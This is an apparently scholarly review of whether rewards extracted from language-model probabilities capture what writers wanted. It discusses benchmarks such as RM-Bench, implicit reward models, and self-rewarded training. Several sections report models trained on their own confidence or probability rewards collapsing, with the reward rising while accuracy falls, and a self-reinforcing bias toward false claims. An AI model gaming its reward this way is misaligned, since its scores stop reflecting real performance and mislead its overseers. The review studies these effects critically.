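Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for why the test works better in reverse. The first is that writers might repeat themselves in case readers miss something. This probably fails, because the researchers derived a version of the test that corrects for such repetition by repeating the first sentence several times, and it still worked better in reverse. The second is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier for readers to take in. If it reduced their effort enough, entailed sentences would get the higher scores. This could account for the reversal,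 but it doesn't yet predict which kinds of entailment will reverse. The researchers also acknowledge that the pattern could come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than from how people write.

The probabilities did carry information about meaning, but anyone who trusted the assumed purpose would have drawn the opposite conclusion from it. The probabilities alone would not have revealed this mistake. The researchers found it by checking the theory against thousands of sentence pairs that people had labelled. No comparable labels exist for what the writers of a web corpus wanted.

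In this test, Merrill and colleagues assumed a purpose for writers and used it to decode relations between sentences, rather than inferring the purpose from the text. When the assumption failed, they learned something about how people write, but to replace it they had to study real examples and make some informed guesses.

### Writing for other reasons

Even if the formula allowed for repetition, it would describe only writers who want to inform readers about the world as they see it. Much writing has a different purpose, and how much of a problem this is depends on what one hopes to infer.

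Deception barely affects the theorem. In the formula, w stands for the writer's beliefs, but the proof treats it only as the picture of the world that she tries to convey. Liars and novelists also have such a picture if their stories are consistent. Their texts would support the same conclusions about which sentences entail which, but no conclusions about what they believe, let alone what they want. A method could therefore pass every test of sentence meaning and still be wrong about the people who wrote the sentences.

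Quotation is more awkward because neighbouring sentences can contradict each other even though nobody has changed their mind. This can happen if the reporter who quoted the minister on his tax then quotes a rival who defends it. A model therefore has to keep track of who said what.

Writers may weigh information against length very differently when their writing is assigned. A student who must reach a thousand words has a reason to prefer the longer of two sentences. If the skincare staff worked from their manager's list, as alleged, the facts in their reviews came more from the list than from anything they noticed about the mask. Some of the evidence in this debate has a similar origin, since the datasets in the 2024 test came from crowd workers. Bender and Koller warn that crowdsourcing is a somewhat unnatural setting for communication.

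People also leave things out. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) question the common assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it occurs in the world. A mismatch between the two is called *reporting bias*. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs. People rarely write that a dog has four legs, but they are likely to mention it if a dog has three. If "three-legged dog" were five times as common in a corpus as "four-legged dog", the endogenous reward at a temperature of 1 would be 1.6 points higher for the three-legged one, assuming everything around the two phrases were equally frequent. This difference would not reflect any writer's wishes about dogs.

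The Gricean formula predicts that writers will leave out the obvious, since stating it takes effort and conveys almost nothing. The assumption behind it is roughly right about these omissions, although it is wrong about how often writers restate what they have just said. The omissions may be the bigger problem for a reward inferred from text, because a low probability can mean either that writers reject a statement or that they all accept it and see no reason to mention it.

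### Inferring an aim and scoring text by it

As with the bought reviews, a model can infer a writer's aim and still give his words a high reward. If the writer is lying, better information about his aim even raises the reward for the lies he would actually tell.

In the experiment with Professor Smith, the model had the same information about the true answers under every prompt. But the prompts suggested different sorts of author, which changed the probability of a true answer. A reward computed from those probabilities would have changed too, so it can favour truth after one prompt and conspiracy theories after another, even when the model's information is the same.

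The gap between text probabilities and writers' intentions is wider when one person writes and another replies. Suppose a woman posts a birdhouse on a woodworking forum and writes that she rarely shows anyone her work but is proud of this piece. Suppose also that 70% of the replies to such posts are one stock suggestion for improvement and 30% are one stock compliment. Even a model that identified with certainty that she wants a compliment would have to give the suggestion a higher probability to predict the replies well. At a temperature of 1, the reward inferred from these probabilities would be 0.85 points higher for the suggestion than for the compliment.

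That reward describes the people who reply, and at best it reflects what *they* wanted to say. To score replies by what the woman wanted, someone would have to extract the model's information about her aim and build a separate score from it. Kwon extracted this kind of information with a classifier trained on labelled messages, but somebody had to know the senders' aims in advance to label them.

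## How well the extracted reward predicts human judgements

If a reward inferred from text reflects what people want, it should at least be higher for whichever of two responses they prefer. Researchers test this on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one labelled as better. They compute both rewards and count how often the better response scores higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

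The labels come from annotators or automatic checks, never from the people who wrote the corpus. A shopper comparing a paid review of the acne mask with a sincere one might prefer the paid one because it is clearer. A reward that scored the paid review higher would match her judgement, but this wouldn't be evidence that the reviewer liked the mask. In the main test below, language models wrote the responses, so there was no human writer whose intention the reward could have matched.

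### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Li and colleagues ran their main test on the benchmark from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Earlier benchmarks often took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead took most of their right and wrong responses from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

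This benchmark defines "better" narrowly. For 129 chat prompts, the better response is free of factual errors, which the researchers inserted into the worse response and annotators then checked. For 529 mathematics and 228 programming prompts, it is correct according to a known answer or a set of software tests. For 441 safety prompts, it refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless request that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A program therefore determined the label for 57% of the prompts, and taste in writing had little influence on the other labels.

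A wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single word. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model trained on human comparisons scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

To measure this bias toward style, Liu and colleagues wrote every right and wrong response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both responses have the same style in the three *normal* comparisons. The right response is more elaborate than the wrong one in the three *easy* comparisons and less elaborate in the three *hard* ones. A hard chat comparison may pair a correct answer of about 40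 tokens with a wrong one of nearly 500.

A score that depended only on correctness would do equally well on all three kinds of comparison, but one that was always higher for the more elaborate response would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

The table gives results, in percentages, for the endogenous reward, the two highest-scoring trained reward models that Li and colleagues list, and two ways of asking a language model to judge. The last two use the same language model as the endogenous reward.

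| Method | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
| Skywork-Reward (trained) | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Asking if one response is good | 64.6 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
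| Asking which of two is better | 61.4 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the endogenous reward can beat reward models trained on expensive human data, but its 0.1-point lead over Skywork-Reward is far too small to be meaningful with 1,327 prompts. The averages also seem to be calculated differently. For the trained models, the printed average is the mean of the four subjects, while the endogenous reward's printed 70.2 is close to the result of counting every prompt equally. Counting prompts equally for both models puts Skywork-Reward ahead by roughly 72.1 to 70.3, and counting subjects equally puts the endogenous reward ahead by 71.5 to 70.1. The fairest reading is a tie, which is still impressive for a method that needs no comparisons of its own. Both trained models date from 2024, so the table doesn't show how the method compares with newer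 ones.

The scores by subject vary much more. On chat, where the wrong responses contain false statements about the world, the endogenous reward is 13.5 points ahead of Nemotron and 15.2 ahead of Skywork-Reward. People writing about Schrödinger's cat mention superposition far more often than they wrongly write "entanglement" instead, so a good predictor should give the error a low probability. In mathematics and programming, the reward does little better than guessing. GPT-4o produced both the right and wrong responses for these subjects in the ordinary way, and another language model may give a wrong solution written by a language model about the same probability as a right one.

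### What the hard comparisons show

The extracted reward carries some information about correctness, since it scores the right response higher 74.4% of the time when the styles match. On hard comparisons this falls to 49.4%, because the wrong response's more elaborate style roughly cancels out the advantage of being correct. Skywork-Reward shows nearly the same pattern, so this weakness is not limited to rewards read from probabilities.

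Surprisingly, though, the published results show the extracted reward doing better on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones. The plain endogenous return tends to penalise long texts, so it would usually favour the short summary and do better on the hard comparisons.

The token weights that Li and colleagues used probably explain part of this. On this benchmark, the weights add up to 13.5 for a 40-token answer and 24.6 for a 406-token answer, so the longer answer has less than twice the total weight instead of ten times. This removes most of the penalty on length, but it doesn't explain why elaborate answers score higher. Their openings may resemble what the model itself would write, or the unequal weights may let the level of the logits affect the score. Li and colleagues give no results for the unweighted sum and don't explain how they chose different weights for different benchmarks.

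Asking the same model whether a response is good gives 57.8% on the hard comparisons and 58.5% on mathematics, both better than the endogenous reward. The model seems to have some information about correctness that is not reflected in its probabilities for the responses. The endogenous reward does better on average, mostly because it is much better on chat, code and the easy comparisons.

### Changing the judge with a prompt

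Li and colleagues also tested the endogenous reward on Multifaceted-Bench, in which each prompt comes with an instruction describing what a particular user wants. The reward agreed with the labels 59.3% of the time on average, ranging from 55.0% to 63.2% across the benchmark's five parts. When asked which of two responses was better, the model agreed with the labels 56.9% of the time.

The other two methods did worse than guessing, at 47.7% and 34.4%. The weaker one asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which must often produce ties, and given its low accuracy, ties were probably counted as errors. The 56.9% method is therefore a more informative comparison, and the endogenous reward's lead over it is modest.

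A third test used questions whose best answer depends on whether the field is academic work, business, literature and art, or entertainment. Li and colleagues gave the model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) for one field at a time and measured how well it agreed with the labels for all four fields.

| System prompt | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
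|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | **76.89** | 67.17 | 57.45 | 52.57 |
| Business | 65.09 | **69.21** | 51.44 | 51.17 |
| Literature and art | 32.00 | 32.94 | **62.97** | 36.12 |
| Entertainment | 30.41 | 38.65 | 38.69 | **72.09** |

Each prompt gave the best result on its own field. The prompts came from the paper that introduced the dataset, so the match may be closer than it would be with a user's own wording.

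Li and colleagues present this as a strength, because a developer could adapt the reward to a user without retraining. But the table also shows that with the entertainment prompt, the reward disagreed with the labels on about 70% of the academic pairs. The model and the two responses had not changed, so the instruction alone reversed most of the rankings. The prompt that named a shopkeeper had a similar effect on the pooled reward for the high street, because it changed whose text the model was predicting. A developer who wants to know what "people" prefer has to choose a prompt first, and that choice may determine the answer.

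### The scores come from a chat model

All of these results come from one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Li and colleagues call it their base model, but "Instruct" means that its developers trained it further to follow instructions. This is the main reason to doubt that the scores support the paper's broader claim that ordinary next-token training already puts a good general reward inside a language model.

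Instruction tuning alone is still next-token prediction, so the theorems apply to it, but it changes whose text the reward describes. Given a question in its usual format, a chat model predicts what an assistant would reply, which it learned mostly from examples that people wrote or selected to show good replies. A high score would then mean that annotators agree with the people who prepared those examples, which is less surprising than agreement with the writers of web text.

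Preference training, which developers usually add after instruction tuning, would be a more serious problem for the claim. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had such training, the test would partly compare one group of annotators' judgements with another's. The model's logits would also no longer be the solution to a next-token prediction problem, so the proof that they reveal the writers' reward would not apply to them.

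The safety score of 91.2% is more likely to reflect later training than the original text. For 284 of the 441 safety prompts, the better response is a refusal. Developers train chatbots to refuse when somebody asks how to make a bomb, but the people whose writing makes up a web corpus probably seldom reply that way. In these 284 pairs, the refusal came from GPT-4o and the harmful answer from a different model with its safeguards removed, so differences in style may also have raised the score.

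The obvious check would be to score the same pairs with the same model before any instruction tuning. Li and colleagues describe their results as initial, and their published tables don't include that run. They did use a model without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in an experiment on training with the reward, but that experiment measured success on mathematics problems rather than agreement with people's judgements.

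### Recovering a goal from a tuned model

An earlier experiment shows how much a model's later training can reveal about the goal of that training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise abusive comments, then used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) write less abusively according to that classifier. The true reward was therefore known, which is never the case for a corpus.

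They then tried to recover this reward from the models' behaviour. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the tuned model with a toxic output from the original model. They scored each output with a weighted sum of the numbers in the original model's *hidden representation*, the internal summary it computes after reading a text. They fitted the weights to make the non-toxic output score higher than the toxic one, and penalised a gap in the wrong direction twice as heavily as they rewarded a gap in the right direction.

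The recovered scores separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, slightly better than the original classifier. The abstract gives a lower figure of "up to 85%". Joselowitz and colleagues take these results as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can uncover what a tuned model was trained to do.

The experiment is less demanding than it sounds, because someone had to sort the outputs into toxic and non-toxic ones first, which gave the method part of the answer. In a toy version, where models completed sentences such as "The *someone* is *adjective*", removing all the toxic examples lowered the precision (the share of texts classed as non-toxic that really were) from about 0.75 to 0.64. Classing every text as non-toxic would give 0.50 on a balanced set, so the method lost some, but not all, of its advantage over that baseline.

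The procedure recovered the goal of the tuning. It was not designed to find out what the writers of Pythia's original corpus wanted, and those writers presumably included many who intended to be abusive. If a reward computed from a tuned model agrees with annotators, the tuning is one obvious source of that agreement.

### Why rewards based on probabilities depend on wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model, trained on the same human comparisons and starting from the same language models. The *implicit* reward model computes a reward from the probabilities of whole responses, using the probability ratio from direct preference optimisation. The *explicit* reward model computes a weighted sum of the values in the hidden representation of the whole response.

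The difference comes from what each model learns from a single comparison. Suppose people prefer the one-word reply "yes" to "no". The explicit model learns to give higher scores to representations like that of "yes". A good language model represents "certainly" similarly, so the score for "certainly" rises too, although the word was not in the training data. The implicit model learns to make the token "yes" more probable and "no" less probable, which may not affect the probability of other words that mean the same thing.

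Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with one-token replies and fixed hidden representations. Suppose "certainly" starts with a probability of 10% and "nope" with 5%, and neither appears in the training comparisons. Training changes other tokens' logits but not those of these two, so "certainly" remains exactly twice as probable as "nope". The implicit reward measures only changes from the reference model, so it gives the two words equal scores and cannot rank them. The explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

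The extracted reward can predict human judgements less well when responses are longer. When two tokens could fill the same place in a sentence, raising the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Training that favours one response may therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of it.

They demonstrated this with questions about whether the reader agrees with a statement. The preferred replies expressed agreement in a few set phrases, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement. The test was very small, though, with only two new wordings on each side.

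The results on ordinary data were less extreme. The table shows averages over six language models with between one and eight billion parameters.

| Training comparisons | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
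| Mathematics | Same kind as in training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were clearly worse when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar. They were better at moving from chat to mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues don't fully explain. Liu and colleagues also found that models tuned by direct preference optimisation, which use an implicit reward, did better on their benchmark than comparable explicit models. The title of Razin and colleagues' paper therefore claims slightly more than the evidence supports.

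A reward read from a model's probabilities can identify right answers even when the model can't produce them. Researchers trained implicit models of this kind to recognise *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the models ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but could not write a single valid route. So the weak mathematics scores of the endogenous reward need not mean that the language model was unable to solve the problems.

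Unlike the endogenous reward, the implicit reward depends on a reference model and on human comparisons. In the example with "certainly" and "nope", the endogenous reward would score "certainly" 0.69 points higher at a temperature of 1, because the word was twice as probable to begin with. Razin and colleagues found that the gap between explicit and implicit models remained when they dropped the reference model. That change brings the formula close to the plain endogenous return, but the models had still been trained on human comparisons.

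Their percentages therefore can't be applied to Li and colleagues' method. That method probably shares the general weakness, because its endogenous reward also depends on a response's exact words. But next-token training on billions of sentences exposes a model to many ways of expressing an idea, so the problem may be milder than in these experiments, which trained on 2,000 chat comparisons or 1,000 mathematics ones.

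### Asking for a verdict

A different approach is to have a base model judge statements. This avoids both the influence of later training and the dependence on how often people write something. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) gave four base models claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and looked for the true-or-false labels that fitted together best.

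The method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, starts with random labels on a few claims. It then repeatedly proposes labelling another claim or changing an existing label. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from the claim and all the other labelled claims. It loses points for contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The search keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to reduce the chance of getting stuck. The researchers use human labels only to check the result.

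On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral judgements from the Norm Bank collection, the labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for all four models. Asking the smallest Llama model directly had worked barely better than guessing. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the same model's score rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant. Models trained on human labels still did as well or better on most of ETHICS.

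This is better evidence about pretraining than the scores from the Qwen chat model, because these models had no instruction tuning or preference training. It suggests that text prediction alone teaches a model a good deal about what people approve of. But ETHICS includes only cases on which annotators largely agreed, so it avoids the disagreements that make pooling difficult. Both collections were also public before these models appeared, so the training data may have included copies.

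The method finds information in the model, whereas the endogenous reward measures how probable a text is. To see how much they differ, suppose both evaluated the review that says the acne mask actually works.

| Method | What the result would depend on |
|---|---|
| Endogenous reward (Li and colleagues) | How probable the review's wording is after the prompt |
| Implicit reward model (Razin and colleagues) | How much training on human comparisons changed that probability |
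| Reward recovered from a tuned model (Joselowitz and colleagues) | Whether the review resembles the tuned model's outputs more than the original model's |
| Coherent labels (Alizadeh and colleagues) | Whether "true" or "false" best fits a claim such as "It is fine to post this review for pay", given the labels on other claims |

The base model could label the claim about paid reviews false and still assign the review a high probability. Only the coherent labels would reflect people's general disapproval of paid reviews, and they would not reflect what this reviewer was trying to do.

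Even a direct verdict can confuse what is true with what people want. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Base models asked directly made errors, by the benchmark's standard, in 11.97% of cases, and the coherent labels cut this to 4.1%. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said that people *should* have the right. Alizadeh and colleagues interpret the errors as social bias, but a model that answers "false" to the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own, may be describing the world accurately. Its answer would then not show what anyone wants.

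## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the reward

If the endogenous reward reflects what writers wanted, text with a higher reward should be better by the writers' standards. Training a model to maximise the reward tests this more directly than Li and colleagues' second theorem, which only limits how far the trained model can fall short of the expert.

### The most probable text

The return ranks responses by their log-probability, so a policy that maximises it with no bonus for unpredictability writes only the most probable response. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) show in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that when the reward is the log-probability, training to completion with this penalty raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales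 the probabilities to sum to one. They call this kind of change *sharpening*.

Closing the high street to cars was the most common of the three answers in the pooled letters, at 42.4%. With β at 1, sharpening squares the three shares and this answer rises to 52%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 97%, although most of the letters asked for something else. Li and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their training experiment. If training at that setting ran to completion on the plain return, a wording 10% more common than another would end up about 15,000 times as common.

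The most probable text can also be unlike anything a competent writer would produce. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model often gave its highest probability to the empty string. This can happen when probability is split among many good translations. For example, if a thousand good translations of a sentence share 90% of the probability equally and the empty string has 1%, each good translation has only 0.09%. The empty string is then the most probable output, even though sampling from the model would produce it only 1% of the time. Holtzman and others reported in the same year that very probable text can be repetitive.

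The most probable response is hard to find, which gives some protection against these failures. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't reliably find it. Suppose 60% of responses start with "a" and are split equally among four endings, so each has a probability of 0.15. The other 40% start with "b", and nine in ten of those have the same ending, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because it starts with "a". Reinforcement learning searches over whole responses and may find the most probable one.

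### Gains in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on its own endogenous reward. The reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so it didn't change during training. The trained model solved a higher percentage of problems on all five benchmarks.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 42.3 | 63.0 | 12.1 | 28.4 | 33.0 |
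| After training | 20.4 | 49.4 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 34.2 | 38.8 |

The 5.8-point gain is real but hard to interpret, because the only comparison is with the untrained model. In the one example Li and colleagues print, the original model failed to solve the problem, drifted into nonsense and began writing Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model staying on task. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites earlier work in which even random or spurious rewards helped some base models. A run with a random reward would have shown how much of the gain depended on the inferred reward.

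The falling token weights also make it doubtful that the reward reflected whether final answers were correct. If the factor of 0.95 applied from the start of each response, a final answer at the three-hundredth token would have had about two ten-millionths of the first token's weight. The reward would mostly have favoured solutions with predictable openings, and perhaps those solutions tend to reach correct answers.

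They also argue that repeating the process adds nothing, because the trained model is already optimal for its reward and would also be optimal for a reward extracted from it. This argument holds only if the first round reaches the maximum. With a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, a second round sharpens the model again. In the earlier toy model, "bc" had a probability of 18%. With β at 1, one round would reduce this to 9%, and a second round, using a reward taken from the new model, would reduce it to 2%.

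Huang and colleagues provide broader evidence that a model's probabilities can identify good solutions. They argue that sharpening can't create information but can make existing information easier to use, because checking how probable a response is takes much less work than finding the most probable one. They tested seven models, nearly all tuned to follow instructions, on six sets of questions covering mathematics, logic and science. For each question, they drew 50 responses from each model and kept the most probable one. This method beat a single random sample for every combination of model and question set. It beat greedy decoding less consistently, though it did so on at least one set for every model.

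They then fine-tuned two of the models on the most probable responses, choosing four combinations that had looked promising. Accuracy rose 1.8% to 19.2% relative to greedy decoding with the original model. These figures are from the best point in training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

In some cases, drawing more responses made the chosen one worse. This happened partly because a weak starting model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and partly because the most probable responses could be too short. On school mathematics, the responses that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct rated most probable skipped the working and so got more answers wrong, which is a milder version of the empty translation problem.

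Majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer, generally improved accuracy more than choosing the most probable response did. Voting ignores wording, so a correct answer isn't penalised for having many possible explanations. It works when mistakes are scattered. For example, if 40% of attempts reach the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong ones, voting selects the right answer. It selects a wrong answer if most attempts share the same misconception.

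### Correcting the preference for short text

*Beyond Imitation* measured the effect of training a model to maximise the log-probability alone. The researchers tuned four base models on demonstrations, then trained each further on a reward taken from the tuned model. GPT-4o compared each model's responses before and after this further training on three sets of instructions. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

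| Model | Log-probability alone | Log-probability minus the checkpoint's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0–49.8% | 60.6–62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.9–46.6% | 55.2–59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3–44.5% | 59.3–61.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.1–50.6% | 58.9–66.8% |

Using the log-probability alone as the reward made the responses worse in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through tuning made them better in all twelve. With the subtraction, a token with a probability of 0.99 under both versions gets a reward of zero, so adding ordinary words no longer lowers the score. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 between the two versions gets a reward of 0.22.

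With this correction, the reward ranks responses by how much more probable the second half of tuning made them, which the researchers call incremental competence. This may well be more useful to measure, but the demonstrations as a whole are no longer optimal under the reward. The copy has to come from roughly the middle of tuning, because earlier and later copies both gave worse results. The best results also came from weighting all tokens equally, whereas Li and colleagues used falling weights.

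GPT-4o judged the responses, and other language models had written some of the demonstrations. The win rates therefore show that GPT-4o's judgements agree with a reward learned partly from other models' text, and they give little information about human writers.

### Gains followed by collapse

Several related methods reward a model for being confident. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which uses *self-certainty* as its only reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the response. For the four-word example at the start, with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, self-certainty is 0.20. If one word had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it would be 2.08.

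Self-certainty at a position doesn't depend on which token comes next. A response scores well if it leads to positions where the model has little doubt about how to continue. Self-certainty is therefore even less connected to anything a writer chose than the endogenous reward is. The paper uses it because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, so confidence may be a sign of competence.

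A problem with this whole family of rewards appears with longer training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of these rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 mathematics problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally come from checking a response against a known answer.) Unlike Li and colleagues, they recomputed the reward from the model as it changed.

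| Reward | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Responses became repetitive |
| Low uncertainty at each token | Responses became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Agreement with the majority answer | Slow decline |

The probability of the whole response ranks responses to a prompt exactly as the plain endogenous return does. When a recent model was trained to maximise this probability, its responses became too short, as the mathematics predicts. Dividing the log-probability by length removes the incentive to be brief but rewards adding predictable text, which led to repetition because repeated text is very predictable. Both failures were already known from work in 2019.

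Training on majority-vote answers at first matched training on the correct answers, and sometimes exceeded it. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of responses per problem. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

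The timing of the failure depended heavily on the starting model. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning was still rewarding mostly correct answers at the end. I am therefore cautious about generalising from the gains Li and colleagues report, which come from a single Qwen model with specialised mathematical training. Their frozen reward and penalty should slow any collapse, but training still pushes the model towards the most probable text.

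Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs with majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. Repeating the problems can't be the cause, since the model saw each one 600 times in the smallest run, which didn't collapse, and fewer than 40 times in the run with 512, which did.

Ding explains the difference by separating what a model learns about each problem from what it learns about all of them. Suppose different problems initially favour different answers, but a little random noise tilts the model towards the same answer on all of them. Before the answers settle, this shared tilt changes some of the majority votes, and training on those votes increases the tilt. With more problems, each one provides a smaller share of the training signal, so its own answer takes longer to settle, but the shared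 tilt is trained by all of them and grows just as fast as before.

In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly this number of problems:

ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here δ is the size of the initial tilt, λ is how strongly a shared preference affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With two possible answers, three votes per problem and initial probabilities of 62% and 38%, G is 0.51. If δ is 0.01, the critical number is about 900 for λ = 0.1 and about 220 for λ = 0.2. If the favoured answer starts above 79%, a small tilt shrinks and there is no collapse.

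Ding tested the idea in a small network. Removing the shared part prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than assuming they all would. It also concerns majority votes rather than log-probabilities, so it applies to the endogenous reward only by analogy. Still, it suggests how a habit common to many prompts could spread to prompts where it was originally rare.

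Li and colleagues warn of a related danger they call self-reinforcing bias. A model may reward itself for claims that fit what it has learned but are false or harmful, and training then makes those claims more common. They suggest adding occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

### Whether the gains recover anyone's aims

The detailed results suggest that accuracy rose because right answers are more common than any particular wrong one. We would also expect a rise if the reward expressed the writers' aims, since people who write solutions to mathematics problems presumably want them to be correct.

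He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward mostly strengthened whatever preference the model already had.

Accuracy can also rise when the reward favours wrong answers. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those answers. It became more confident in its mistakes, yet its accuracy improved on two separate mathematics benchmarks. In a smaller test, training on single problems, for which the model's favoured answers were mostly wrong, led it to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. So a better benchmark score doesn't establish that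 the reward was right about the training problems, let alone that it captured why anybody wrote about them.

I think the gains show that these models already contained a good deal of information about correct mathematics, and that sharpening made it easier to extract. To learn whether the reward reflects writers' aims, we would need text in which what people commonly write differs from what they wanted, along with some record of what they wanted. The acne reviews would be a suitable case.

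### Scoring somebody else's words

A different method uses the same probabilities but scores text from the dataset. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had a model write some reasoning after each question. The reward was the log-probability the model then gave to the dataset's reference answer. Because that answer is fixed, the model can't raise its reward by giving a shorter or more repetitive one. Training also included ordinary next-token prediction on the reference answer.

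Training with the log-probability reward improved the accuracy of two instruction-tuned models, each with three billion parameters, on the MATH benchmark. With greedy decoding, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 43.3% for the Llama model and from 21.2% to 56.8% for the Qwen model. Rewarding only correct answers gave similar results, at 42.7% and 55.9%. When the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, the log-probability reward did clearly worse than the correctness reward, at 34.7% against 41.4% for Llama and 44.2% against 55.4% for Qwen.

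Using the probability itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, also worked on these short answers but failed on long ones. At the Llama model's initial average per token, a 200-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², a reward so small that the model could learn almost nothing from it. Models could still learn from the log-probability reward on long proofs, but they stopped reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and it predicted the reference proofs no better than a model tuned on them without any reasoning. Penalising short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse.

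This reward is more closely connected to a writer than the endogenous reward is, because it measures how well the model predicts words that somebody else supplied, although the reference answers need not come from people. Suppose the reference text were the paid review of the acne mask. Reasoning that the reviewer worked for the company and had a list of points to cover would make the cooling feel and the green colour easier to predict, so it would raise the reward. The method could therefore encourage a model to work out a writer's aims whenever they help to predict her words. But it would also train the model to produce the paid review, and in the experiments with long answers the reasoning nearly disappeared.

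## What changes when the training text is changed

To check whether a recovered reward matches writers' aims, we need a record of those aims, and web corpora almost never include one. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing text whose purpose they already know, such as text written entirely by chess players trying to win, or documents all written by a program following instructions. If two models differ only in their training text, any difference between them beyond chance must come from that text.

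### Weak players, stronger play

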